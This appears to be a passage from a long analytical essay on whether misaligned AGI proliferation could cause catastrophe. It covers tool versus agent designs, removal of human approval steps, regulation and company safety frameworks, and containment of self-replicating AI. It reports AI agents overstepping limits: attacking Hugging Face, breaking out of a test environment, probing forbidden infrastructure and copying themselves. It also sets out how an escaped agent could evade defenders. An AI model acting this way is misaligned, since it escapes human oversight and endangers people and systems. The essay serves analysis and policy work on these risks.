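Narrower systems without goals in the world have been very successful. The best-known example Bengio and colleagues give is predicting how proteins fold. That success doesn't show that the same approach would extend to nearly all intellectual work, which AGI must be able to do.

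### Whether advice is safe

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that "show the user a plan" is much harder to program than it sounds. To explain a plan, a system needs a model of the user and some standard for choosing among explanations, and either could go wrong. He borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

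Drexler's scoring rule should prevent this case, because it gives the system no credit for what its report does to the reader. But it doesn't guarantee that the report is complete. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's worry that a summary might leave out a plan's most important drawback or present it in the best light. Gwern adds that people will check less as they come to trust the tool.

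Some plans are easy to judge. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering offers to kill everyone or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal, and anybody would know which to reject. Yudkowsky was more concerned about a tool that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People could not tell from the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. They could make and test a little of it, but they can't test every plan on a small scale first.

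Bad advice could therefore cause a disaster, but a different kind from the one in the proliferation argument. If people notice that a tool's plan is going wrong, they can stop following it, and the tool will do nothing to prevent them. The closest earlier case is the contaminated polio vaccine of 1955, which the authorities were able to withdraw.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's advice could lead its owner to make it an agent. A tool looking for the most effective plan has to consider all its owner's resources, including itself. Because the tool is one of the most effective of these, the best plan may be to let it act. Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. It could recommend this plan honestly, and the owner might well agree.

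### What it costs to keep a person involved

An owner might reach the same conclusion without asking, because a person who approves every step is slow. Gwern makes the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. However fast the machine gets, this can never exceed 1/*h*.

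Suppose a person reviews an AI's work, and the reviews at first take a tenth of the total time. The owner hardly notices the delay. If the AI becomes nine times as fast, the same reviews take up half of the total time, and removing them would double the speed. The pressure to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves, even if reviewing gets no slower.

People can also make a program's results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, and later people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

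Drexler agrees that speed will lead people to hand over decisions in areas such as financial trading and missile defence. But he expects leaders to keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can pick one quickly. This may be right about presidents and chief executives, but the attack on Hugging Face resulted from thousands of small technical choices, the kind Drexler expects people to hand over.

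Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. His examples also come mostly from fields where speed is unusually valuable, so they are better evidence that there is pressure to adopt agents than of how strong it is in an ordinary office. But the companies building the most capable systems are responding to that pressure. Bengio and colleagues say that these companies now concentrate on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users. *AGI isn't just a technology* finds it implausible that people will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI, and premise 2 of the proliferation argument needs only some builders to continue.

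Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can, by giving answers and taking no other action, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose which data to study and which experiments to run, which lets it learn faster.

This argument establishes less than it appears to, because it doesn't show how large an agent's advantage would be, and many of the "actions" Gwern lists take place inside the computation. One is attention, by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Translation software uses it without acting on the outside world. Choosing experiments is a more serious advantage, but the Scientist AI would choose them too. It would, however, lose time while people carried them out.

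### Whether training creates goals

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book also claims that AIs become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. If so, a developer who tries to build a tool might end up with an autonomous agent. The argument has four steps.

1. Long and difficult tasks contain obstacles that developers did not foresee.
2. Training rewards attempts that succeed, so it strengthens whatever got the system past the obstacles.
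3. It strengthens a general tendency to pursue results, as well as particular tricks.
4. The system keeps this tendency when people use it for other tasks.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Drexler objects to step 2, arguing that training also discourages activity unrelated to the task because it wastes resources. This is true of forbidden actions that only waste time, but training can reward those that help finish the task, as happened with the OpenAI research model that learned to probe infrastructure it was supposed to leave alone.

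Some evidence supports steps 3 and 4. The website gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it got past an obstacle in a way nobody had trained it to. In both cases, though, the aim came from the assigned task. The systems' persistence carried over from training to a new task, which is weaker than having a lasting goal that they would pursue whatever people asked them to do.

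Avoiding this kind of training would not rule out agents. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but can imitate a person with a goal if its input describes that goal. People pursuing goals wrote much of the text it learned from. Gwern had thought this concern mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early model trained by prediction alone, could imitate agents.

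The Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by explaining what people write instead of imitating it. Bengio and colleagues also give a reason to think that a hidden goal would not arise in it by accident. Simpler theories start with a higher probability, and each extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe a theory halves that probability. Ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate goal would need many more bits. This reasoning holds for an ideal system, which a real neural network would only approximate, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research on the danger.

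### The same weights in different harnesses

Even a model with a strong tendency to pursue results can do little if it only returns text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an agent, the harness runs the model in a loop. The model receives the current situation and chooses an action, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again.

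One of the models they studied was Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which also copied itself in the Palisade experiments. They first had their models answer scientific questions directly. Then they put the same models in a harness that let them edit files, fetch web pages and run commands, and gave them up to 20 minutes to complete tasks such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. The same model could therefore answer questions, assist with research or replicate itself, depending on the harness and the instructions.

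Across more than 18,000 runs, the information the agent received affected its results more than model size did. Asking the agent to check its work did little to change how it checked, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed its behaviour substantially. How a system is built can evidently matter more than what it is asked to do. But over half of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration, so knowing an agent's set-up is not enough to predict what it will do.

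Wiedmann and colleagues did not vary how much human approval the agents needed. OpenAI came closer to testing this. It found that using the harness and standing instructions from its public products could make agents far less likely to compromise infrastructure, although the model's training also mattered.

A hypothetical example shows what a harness changes. A company wants to cut its cloud computing bill by a third and uses the same model weights in four different harnesses.

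| Harness | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Suggests looking for idle servers | Find the servers and shut them down |
| Can read the company's records | Names 40 idle servers | Decide which to shut down, and do it |
| Can change servers and keep notes, with approval for each change | Prepares each shutdown and waits | Approve or reject it |
| The same, with automatic approval | Shuts down servers, checks the bill and looks for further savings, for a month | Nothing, unless they notice a problem |

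The program that runs the system in the last row could be very short.

1. Give the model the goal, its notes and the latest results.
2. Ask it for the next action.
3. Carry out the action.
4. Save the result and return to step 1, unless the goal has been reached.

If a person had to approve each action, step 3 would be "show the action to a person, and carry it out if the person agrees". The difference between having and not having this approval step is almost exactly Karnofsky's distinction between a tool and an agent, and a programmer can remove the step in minutes. The company would have a motive to remove it, because if the system proposed 200 changes a day and each took three minutes to review, the reviews would take ten hours.

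Suppose one department locks its servers because it wants to keep them. The text-only system never finds out. The system in the last row finds that the lock blocks its goal, and if training has made it persistent, it may look for a way around it. If it can also start new servers and read its own weights, it has what it needs to copy itself. The model is equally misaligned in all four rows, but only the system in the last row can act on that misalignment without anyone's agreement.

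A similar program would turn the Scientist AI into an agent. It would list possible actions and query the Scientist AI for the probability of achieving the goal if someone took each one. It would then carry out the most promising action, add the result to the next query and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do something like this, even inadvertently. They propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI should refuse dangerous questions, but someone with the weights could leave that copy out. In a conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky had accepted that adding a loop to a tool AGI would probably make it a general agent.

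Whoever deploys a model can therefore choose whether to make it autonomous, and a company can sell access to a capable AI that only answers questions. But anyone who has the weights can make the model autonomous by writing a short program. Nothing equivalent would make a nuclear warhead autonomous. An engineer could connect one to a computer that launched it automatically, but the warhead would then be automated only in the way a landmine is, with no ability to plan.

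### Fifty builders, five agents

If most builders made only systems that answer questions, the risk in the proliferation argument would fall but not disappear. In the earlier example, fifty independent builders had about a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one misaligned AGI. If 45 of them built only question-answerers, the chance that at least one of the other five ran a misaligned agent would be about 23 per cent. But those five would probably be less careful than average. If each had a 20 per cent chance of failure instead of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 67 per cent.

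Karnofsky expected that a programmer who released an AGI as an agent in a race for power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would probably ignore any theory of alignment too. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He was also sceptical of premise 5, that an aligned AI could prevent the catastrophe. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if someone relied on a safety proof to let an extremely powerful AGI act without restrictions, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof.

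Good tools might also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as planners are largely harmless now but would speed up the agents people eventually build. It raises the possibility that society should therefore develop agents sooner and planners more slowly, so that the first powerful agents have weaker planners to use. Drexler answers this kind of worry by arguing that defenders would have the tools too. A new agent would face people who already had excellent advice and security services and could give those services far more resources than the agent had.

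Bengio and colleagues are less confident that defenders could protect people without an agent of their own. They suggest that someone might make a rogue superintelligence by converting a non-agentic AI into an agent, and that a safe, agentic superintelligence may be necessary to protect humanity from it. This is close to premise 5, although protecting people from a rogue system is a more limited aim than stopping every other project.

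The disagreement is partly about speed. By Gwern's reasoning, defenders who had to approve each step would fall behind an attacker that did not wait for approval. Drexler thinks people could approve a strategy in advance and leave quick responses to machines, much as American nuclear strategy took decades to plan but allows for an immediate counterstrike. Those machines would then need some autonomy.

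## Whether autonomy can be regulated

A builder who wants to avoid making an autonomous agent can choose a design like Drexler's or Bengio's. But the proliferation argument is about careless builders, and a safe design gives no protection against those who don't use it.

1. A careless builder chooses the most useful design without giving much thought to the danger.
2. An agent that acts without approval is usually more useful than one that waits for it.
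3. So a careless builder will limit an agent's autonomy only if someone requires it.
4. A requirement achieves little unless someone checks that builders comply, and unless the limit is hard to remove afterwards.

Therefore, safe designs weaken the proliferation argument only where the law requires them, inspectors can check them and users cannot easily undo them.

Unlike a threat of retaliation, a rule can restrain a builder who thinks an AGI is safe. He can follow it regardless, just as an electrician fits a circuit breaker whether or not he expects a fire. An inspector could check that an agent needs approval for its actions without deciding whether the agent is dangerous. Most careless builders are also ordinary companies with customers, insurers and lawyers, and would probably obey a rule that was inexpensive to follow even if inspections were rare.

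Limits on an AI system's autonomy are hard to keep in place. For their replication experiments, Air and colleagues ran the open-weight models in two ready-made harnesses with a built-in approval step for commands, which they turned off with a setting called "YOLO mode". People can also remove a circuit breaker, but few have a reason to, whereas an approval step delays their work every day.

### Replicators that nobody needed

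Premise 2 is false for some technologies, and those have been the easiest to restrain. Early designs for molecular manufacturing relied on tiny free-floating machines that would copy themselves until there were enough of them to build something useful. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that a desktop-sized factory with its molecular tools fixed in place could do the same work. It could make the parts for another factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but it would need people to supply the instructions and could not move around or live off natural materials.

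Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should prohibit free-living replicators, since building one would be very difficult and bring little benefit. They worried more about the weapons that nanotechnology factories might produce. Others in the field had already drawn up voluntary guidelines, completed in 1999 and 2000, which ruled out replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle trace these guidelines back to Drexler's first book and a decade of discussion at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Nobody has built a working replicator, so the guidelines have not been tested on anyone who has one.

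Replication in AI resembles this case. Customers pay for an agent's work, and a company that needs more agents can start them itself, so it would lose little by denying agents access to their own weights. It could not easily remove an agent's ability to copy itself, though, because that ability comes mostly from ordinary skill at administering computers. The company would lose more by restricting autonomy, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

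Gene drives show how a designer can limit copying without eliminating it. Esvelt and other biologists proposed "daisy-chain" drives, which spread for a while and then stop. In a version with three elements, A, B and C, C makes B copy itself onto the other chromosome of its pair, and B does the same for A, which carries the trait the designers want. Nothing makes C copy itself this way, so only half of a carrier's offspring inherit it.

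Suppose that a single released insect carries all three elements, that each carrier mates with a wild insect and leaves two offspring, and that the elements do no harm. On average, each generation then has one carrier of C. That carrier passes B to both its offspring, so B gains one carrier per generation and has 11 after ten generations. A gains as many carriers in each generation as B had in the previous one, and reaches 56. The number of insects carrying a self-sustaining drive would double every generation and reach 1,024. In practice, C will probably harm its carriers slightly and die out, after which B stops spreading and eventually A does too.

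This restraint suits a town that wants to alter its own mice, because a local change needs the consent of far fewer people. It is a serious drawback for anyone trying to suppress malaria mosquitoes across Africa, because a daisy-chain drive would need many releases, while a self-sustaining drive could reach villages that no release team visits. Target Malaria, a research consortium, has worked on self-sustaining drives for this reason.

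A developer could set a limit on an AI agent's replication similar to a daisy-chain drive's, for example by letting the agent make three copies of itself and letting each of those copies make two more. But the limit would be a number in the harness, and an agent with control of its computer could change it. Someone who wanted to restore a daisy-chain drive's missing link would need a laboratory, although biologists worry that a chance rearrangement of the drive's elements could also restore it.

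### Weapons that work better alone

Governments have found autonomy much harder to give up in war. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, but by 2024 they had still not agreed on a treaty. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

The war in Ukraine made autonomy more valuable, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can steer itself for the last few hundred metres may still hit its target. Checking compliance with limits on autonomy would also be difficult. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera and processor, and a software update can turn one into the other after an inspector has left.

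Even an agreed limit on a weapon can fail when keeping to it becomes a disadvantage. Most of the world's states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. Inspectors can count mines, but the treaty lets a member withdraw with six months' notice.

States have agreed more easily to limit autonomy where they did not want it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. A leader has little to gain by handing that decision to a machine, whereas an AI company has a great deal to gain from agents that work without supervision. In this respect the company is closer to an army that wants autonomous drones because its remotely controlled ones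 are being jammed.

### Red lines and laws

In March 2024, scientists at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) proposed an international limit on AI replication. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI must not be able to replicate or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The ban covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. To enforce it, the scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the line. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

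This proposal addresses the careless builder with a requirement, a check and a penalty. But it forbids the ability to replicate, and open-weight models already have that ability in the laboratory. The Palisade agents had a person's approval, but they completed the steps without assistance, and an agent that can do this when told to can presumably do it when not told to. The statement's red line on power-seeking instead forbids *actions* that unduly increase an AI's power. A similar rule about replication would be easier to obey, but a regulator could detect a breach only after the copying had begun.

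Following the clause about new systems would also mean giving up a lot, because several companies are trying to get AI to build better AI without close human involvement, and the clause would stop that.

According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the statement to them. MIRI's memo lists later signs of interest, including a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". In September 2026, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned about systems that disobey, deceive or break containment. MIRI selected these statements to show that China is willing to negotiate, but none of them commits China to a limit on autonomy.

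Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later attacked, made a more radical proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how much control people give up, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs its own code without human constraint. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should stop short of the highest. A weakness of this rule is that a customer, rather than the developer, may be the one who moves a model to that level.

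Existing laws regulate how developers manage risk and do not prohibit autonomous agents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. *Safety Security Framework* (2025) defines loss of control in the same way, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and power-seeking among its possible sources. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

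California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls or acting autonomously in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same. This closely follows California's law.

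These laws leave much of the detail to the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that eleven other companies copied Anthropic's idea of a safety framework, and that such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, which dangers the company chooses to include affects what the law requires of it.

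### How Anthropic and OpenAI demoted replication

Air and colleagues report that both companies have reduced the importance of autonomous replication in their frameworks. The companies' documents largely confirm this.

| Framework | Date | Treatment of autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | A trigger for stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | A "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation |
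| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Not among the four capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, first version | December 2023 | Part of a tracked category, at the highest risk level |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | A research category |

Anthropic's original trigger was low. As quoted in IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a model met it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and later decided that replication at this level did not justify stronger safeguards. An agent that fails nine times out of ten is unlikely to sustain a population of copies, so that decision is reasonable, but this is a reason to raise the threshold rather than remove it. The same document describes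 the greater danger as systems that earn their own money and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down.

The checkpoint that replaced the trigger was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's measurements suggest that Anthropic's models can now do tasks of this length, but the company has since rewritten the policy. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the new structure to a collective action problem: if one developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic no longer promises to meet its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do, but not why replication is missing from the policy.

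The nearest of the four thresholds concerns misaligned systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. An AI could do this without copying itself or leaving the organisation's computers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes an earlier step in this direction. Version 2.0 dropped "containment", which was meant partly to stop a model from sending out its own weights, and replaced it with security against people stealing them.

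OpenAI's explanation is more specific. Under its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI thought its account of how replication could lead to such harm was "not yet sufficiently mature". The Palisade and AISI experiments have since made replication easier to measure, but they do not show how it would kill thousands of people.

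In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects to this standard. He thinks it is hopeless to defend only against threats that one can describe in detail, especially when an AI could act on its own. The objection has some force, because an AI that can plan may find a route its developer did not imagine. OpenAI could answer that if the standard accepted unspecified threats, every capability would meet it.

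Air and colleagues conclude that replication "no longer gates releases" at OpenAI. That is true of replication alone, but OpenAI's definition of replication excludes harm that depends on a tracked capability such as hacking. A model that spread by breaking into computers could therefore still reach OpenAI's cybersecurity limits. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

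The events of 2026 tested that promise. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that experts suspected the models that attacked Hugging Face had crossed into a category covered by such rules. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level, and described work on stronger monitoring and containment. OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached that level, and began releasing it two days later with restrictions on its cyber abilities. The release did not necessarily break the policy, which allows work to continue once the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI both wrote that standard and judged whether it had met it.

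On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) candidly lists its own lapses during the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations completed three days late and a change to the autonomy tests that the policy arguably did not permit. But a company careful enough to publish such a list is not the careless builder the argument is about. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary in its announcement of version 3.0, and nothing obliges a newcomer to adopt one. Anthropic's firmest promises also depend on its competitors. It commits to delaying development for safety while it has a significant lead, and it aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. Both conditions will probably become harder to meet as the ability to build AGI spreads, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

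### Models that anyone can download

A rule that binds developers loses most of its effect once they publish a model's weights. Suppose a misaligned model is harmless as long as a person approves its actions. If 10,000 people run it and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of removing the approval step, about ten will do so on average, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000. A single careless user is enough to make the model dangerous, even if the developer was careful in every other respect.

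The small size of some capable models makes enforcement harder. According to Pan and colleagues, their smallest successful model, with 14 billion parameters, can run on a personal computer. Rules based on training compute may also miss such models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one that copied itself from Canada to India, would therefore need about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for an earlier family of models. That is below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

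Chip controls could limit who trains powerful models much more effectively than who runs them. Training this model on one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, would take about 1,200 years at half the chip's peak speed, so a developer needs a large data centre, which an inspector can find. Once trained, the model can run on a single A100.

Hosting companies could check the identity of some of the people who run AI agents. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs. A similar check on anyone renting a powerful processor would make it harder for an agent to rent one without a person's help, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using hijacked machines. Sites that distribute model weights could also remove dangerous models. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from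 Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Removal would prevent such downloads, but the agent could still copy the weights it already had.

Governments could also require agents to carry an identifier that links them to a responsible person or company. An escaped agent would have good reason to discard or forge its identifier. The requirement might still help if banks and websites refused to deal with unidentified agents, because those agents would find it harder to earn and spend money. But banks and websites would then have to distinguish agents from people, which could mean that people have to identify themselves too.

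Liability is probably the best remedy for ordinary carelessness, since a company that must pay for the damage has a reason to keep the approval step. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners expect to lose only $10 million. A legislator could reduce this gap by requiring insurance or by imposing heavy penalties for near misses such as the Hugging Face attack.

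The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and so cover AI. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so they may not apply to someone who shares a modified model without charge.

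## Whether a copying agent could be stopped after release

Laws and liability can make an escape less likely, but some builder may still lose control of an AGI. Premise 3 of the proliferation argument, that one misaligned AGI is enough for a worldwide catastrophe, assumes that nobody could then contain or remove it. Whether that is true depends on what the AGI needs to keep running and how its abilities compare with its opponents'.

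### What an escaped AI depends on

Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 432* that language models are so large that a self-copying one would have to run as a parasite on other people's machines. The owners of those machines pay for the electricity and can unplug them.

| What the AI needs | What defenders can do | How the AI might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Clear hijacked processors, and track who buys and rents the most powerful ones | Run more slowly on weaker devices |
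| Electricity | Cut the power to a building or a region | Keep copies in several countries |
| Networks | Quarantine infected machines and block their traffic | Hide in ordinary traffic, or wait |
| Money | Freeze accounts | Steal, or hijack machines instead of renting them |
| Human help | Warn people, and prosecute those who knowingly assist | Pose as a person or an ordinary company |

A running copy needs a chip and electricity, so defenders can stop it by taking away either. It can run for a while without a network, and a copy on a hijacked machine may not need money. But stopping a copy doesn't delete it. Its weights stay on the disk without power, and it may start again when the machine does.

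An agent is easier to copy without its model, but it then depends on more people. The essay *Personality self-replicators* says that agents like those built with OpenClaw, a framework for long-running agents, are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. Nobody would notice a transfer that small. But the copies stop working if the company that runs their model closes the account, unless they can use models already on their host machines. Clark describes a prototype from the security company Dreadnode that takes over AI software on the machine it infects, and hopes the prototype will make people think about how to isolate such software.

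### How fast people clean infected devices

The best evidence on removal comes from botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic's October study of household devices cites an encouraging result on Mirai, a program that hijacks cameras, routers and similar devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of infections were gone in 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers were not notified.

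The figures come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), a study done with a European internet provider that had several million customers. The researchers randomly assigned customers with infected devices to three groups. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved domains, and if they tried to visit any other site, they saw instructions for cleaning the device.

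| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine and instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine therefore added 18 percentage points to the clean-up rate, but most of the clean-up would have happened without it. Mirai does not survive a restart, so people often removed it unknowingly by switching a device off. Among the provider's business customers, who received no notification and probably restart their devices less often, only 58 per cent were clean after 14 days.

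An AI that saved itself to disk would survive a restart. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* examined QSnatch, a program that does this on network storage devices. About 30 per cent of QSnatch infections were still present after 180 days, and the study concludes that outside intervention is critical for persistent infections.

In the earlier growth model, if removal happens at a constant rate, the quarantine figures correspond to 0.64 removals per copy per day, so each copy would have to produce another every 1.6 days to keep the population from shrinking. Without notification, one new copy every four days would be enough, and at the QSnatch removal rate, one every 150 days.

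On cheap hardware, the larger model in Anthropic's experiments might produce a copy every three to six days at best. Quarantine at the Mirai rate would eliminate the copies, while removal at the QSnatch rate would let them multiply until they ran out of hosts. A copy split across 15 television boxes would also stop working if it lost one box and had no spare. It would lose a box about every six hours at the Mirai rate without notification, and about every ten days at the QSnatch rate.

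Quarantine also works only on infections that the provider knows about. The monitoring service this provider relied on detected about a tenth of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed each day by other means. If a tenth of the devices were quarantined and the rest were cleaned at the rate seen without notification, the average removal rate would rise only from 0.25 to 0.29 per day. The researchers also expect quarantine to be hard to extend to more providers, which have weak incentives to pay for it.

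A more hopeful result is that only five of the 97 customers quarantined in an earlier part of the study had another infection in the next five months, although vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference. If reinfection were as rare among customers' devices for AI copies, an agent would usually lose a host as well as a copy when a device was cleared.

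### Surviving and winning

Anthropic's researchers expect some copies to survive. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their advice to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". They imagine, for example, a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices.

A population of self-copying agents could persist as long as it found neglected machines faster than people cleaned them. Causing a worldwide catastrophe would be harder, because the agents would have to defeat people defending something important, such as a power grid, a laboratory or an army. A population that people never managed to eradicate might therefore still be unable to cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI confined to a botnet of two million devices would have at most about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips. It could commit a great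 deal of fraud but could not take over a country.

A weak population of copies might still become a strong one by stealing the weights of a better model or breaking into a data centre. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each year, it would be about 39 per cent over 50 years. The yearly chance might fall, however, because defenders would improve and copies that kept their original weights would become outdated.

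### Pulses, shutdowns and hunter AIs

If clearing machines one by one failed, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure the AI used. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

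An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might do more harm to people than to the AI. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Power grids would be more exposed, and people would need them to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

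A second possibility is to shut down the internet. The domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses, relies on root servers run by twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all twelve shut down their servers, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Physically disconnecting the network would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, although disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important undersea cables might disrupt most traffic.

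Shutting down the internet would damage finance, public safety and much else, and it would not delete any copies of the agent. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

Vermeer's third measure is to release other AI systems. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy themselves and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other measures, but highly speculative. A hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI relied on hijacked devices. But the restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might make it too weak to win.

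Vermeer concludes that existing tools would probably not work and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. This gives some support to premise 3, but he assumes an unusually dangerous opponent that has great influence over physical systems and can survive without human maintenance. He also deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which he thinks would probably be better if defenders could identify specific targets.

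To stop a copying agent, governments would need to know that it was responsible for the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs was to identify correctly who was responsible. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign state might retaliate against it and lose the cooperation needed for the clean-up.

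### A world that already has capable AIs

Vermeer's hunter would be a weapon built for an emergency. A more optimistic argument is that suitable defenders could already be working throughout the economy when a careless builder produces a misaligned AGI.

1. AIs that are aligned well enough to do research and run industry will already have discovered most of the attacks available to a newcomer, and developed defences against them.
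2. They will have far more chips, factories and money than the newcomer.
3. A newcomer that is no more capable than they are will therefore be unable to overpower them.

So a misaligned AGI that arrives late is not enough for a catastrophe.

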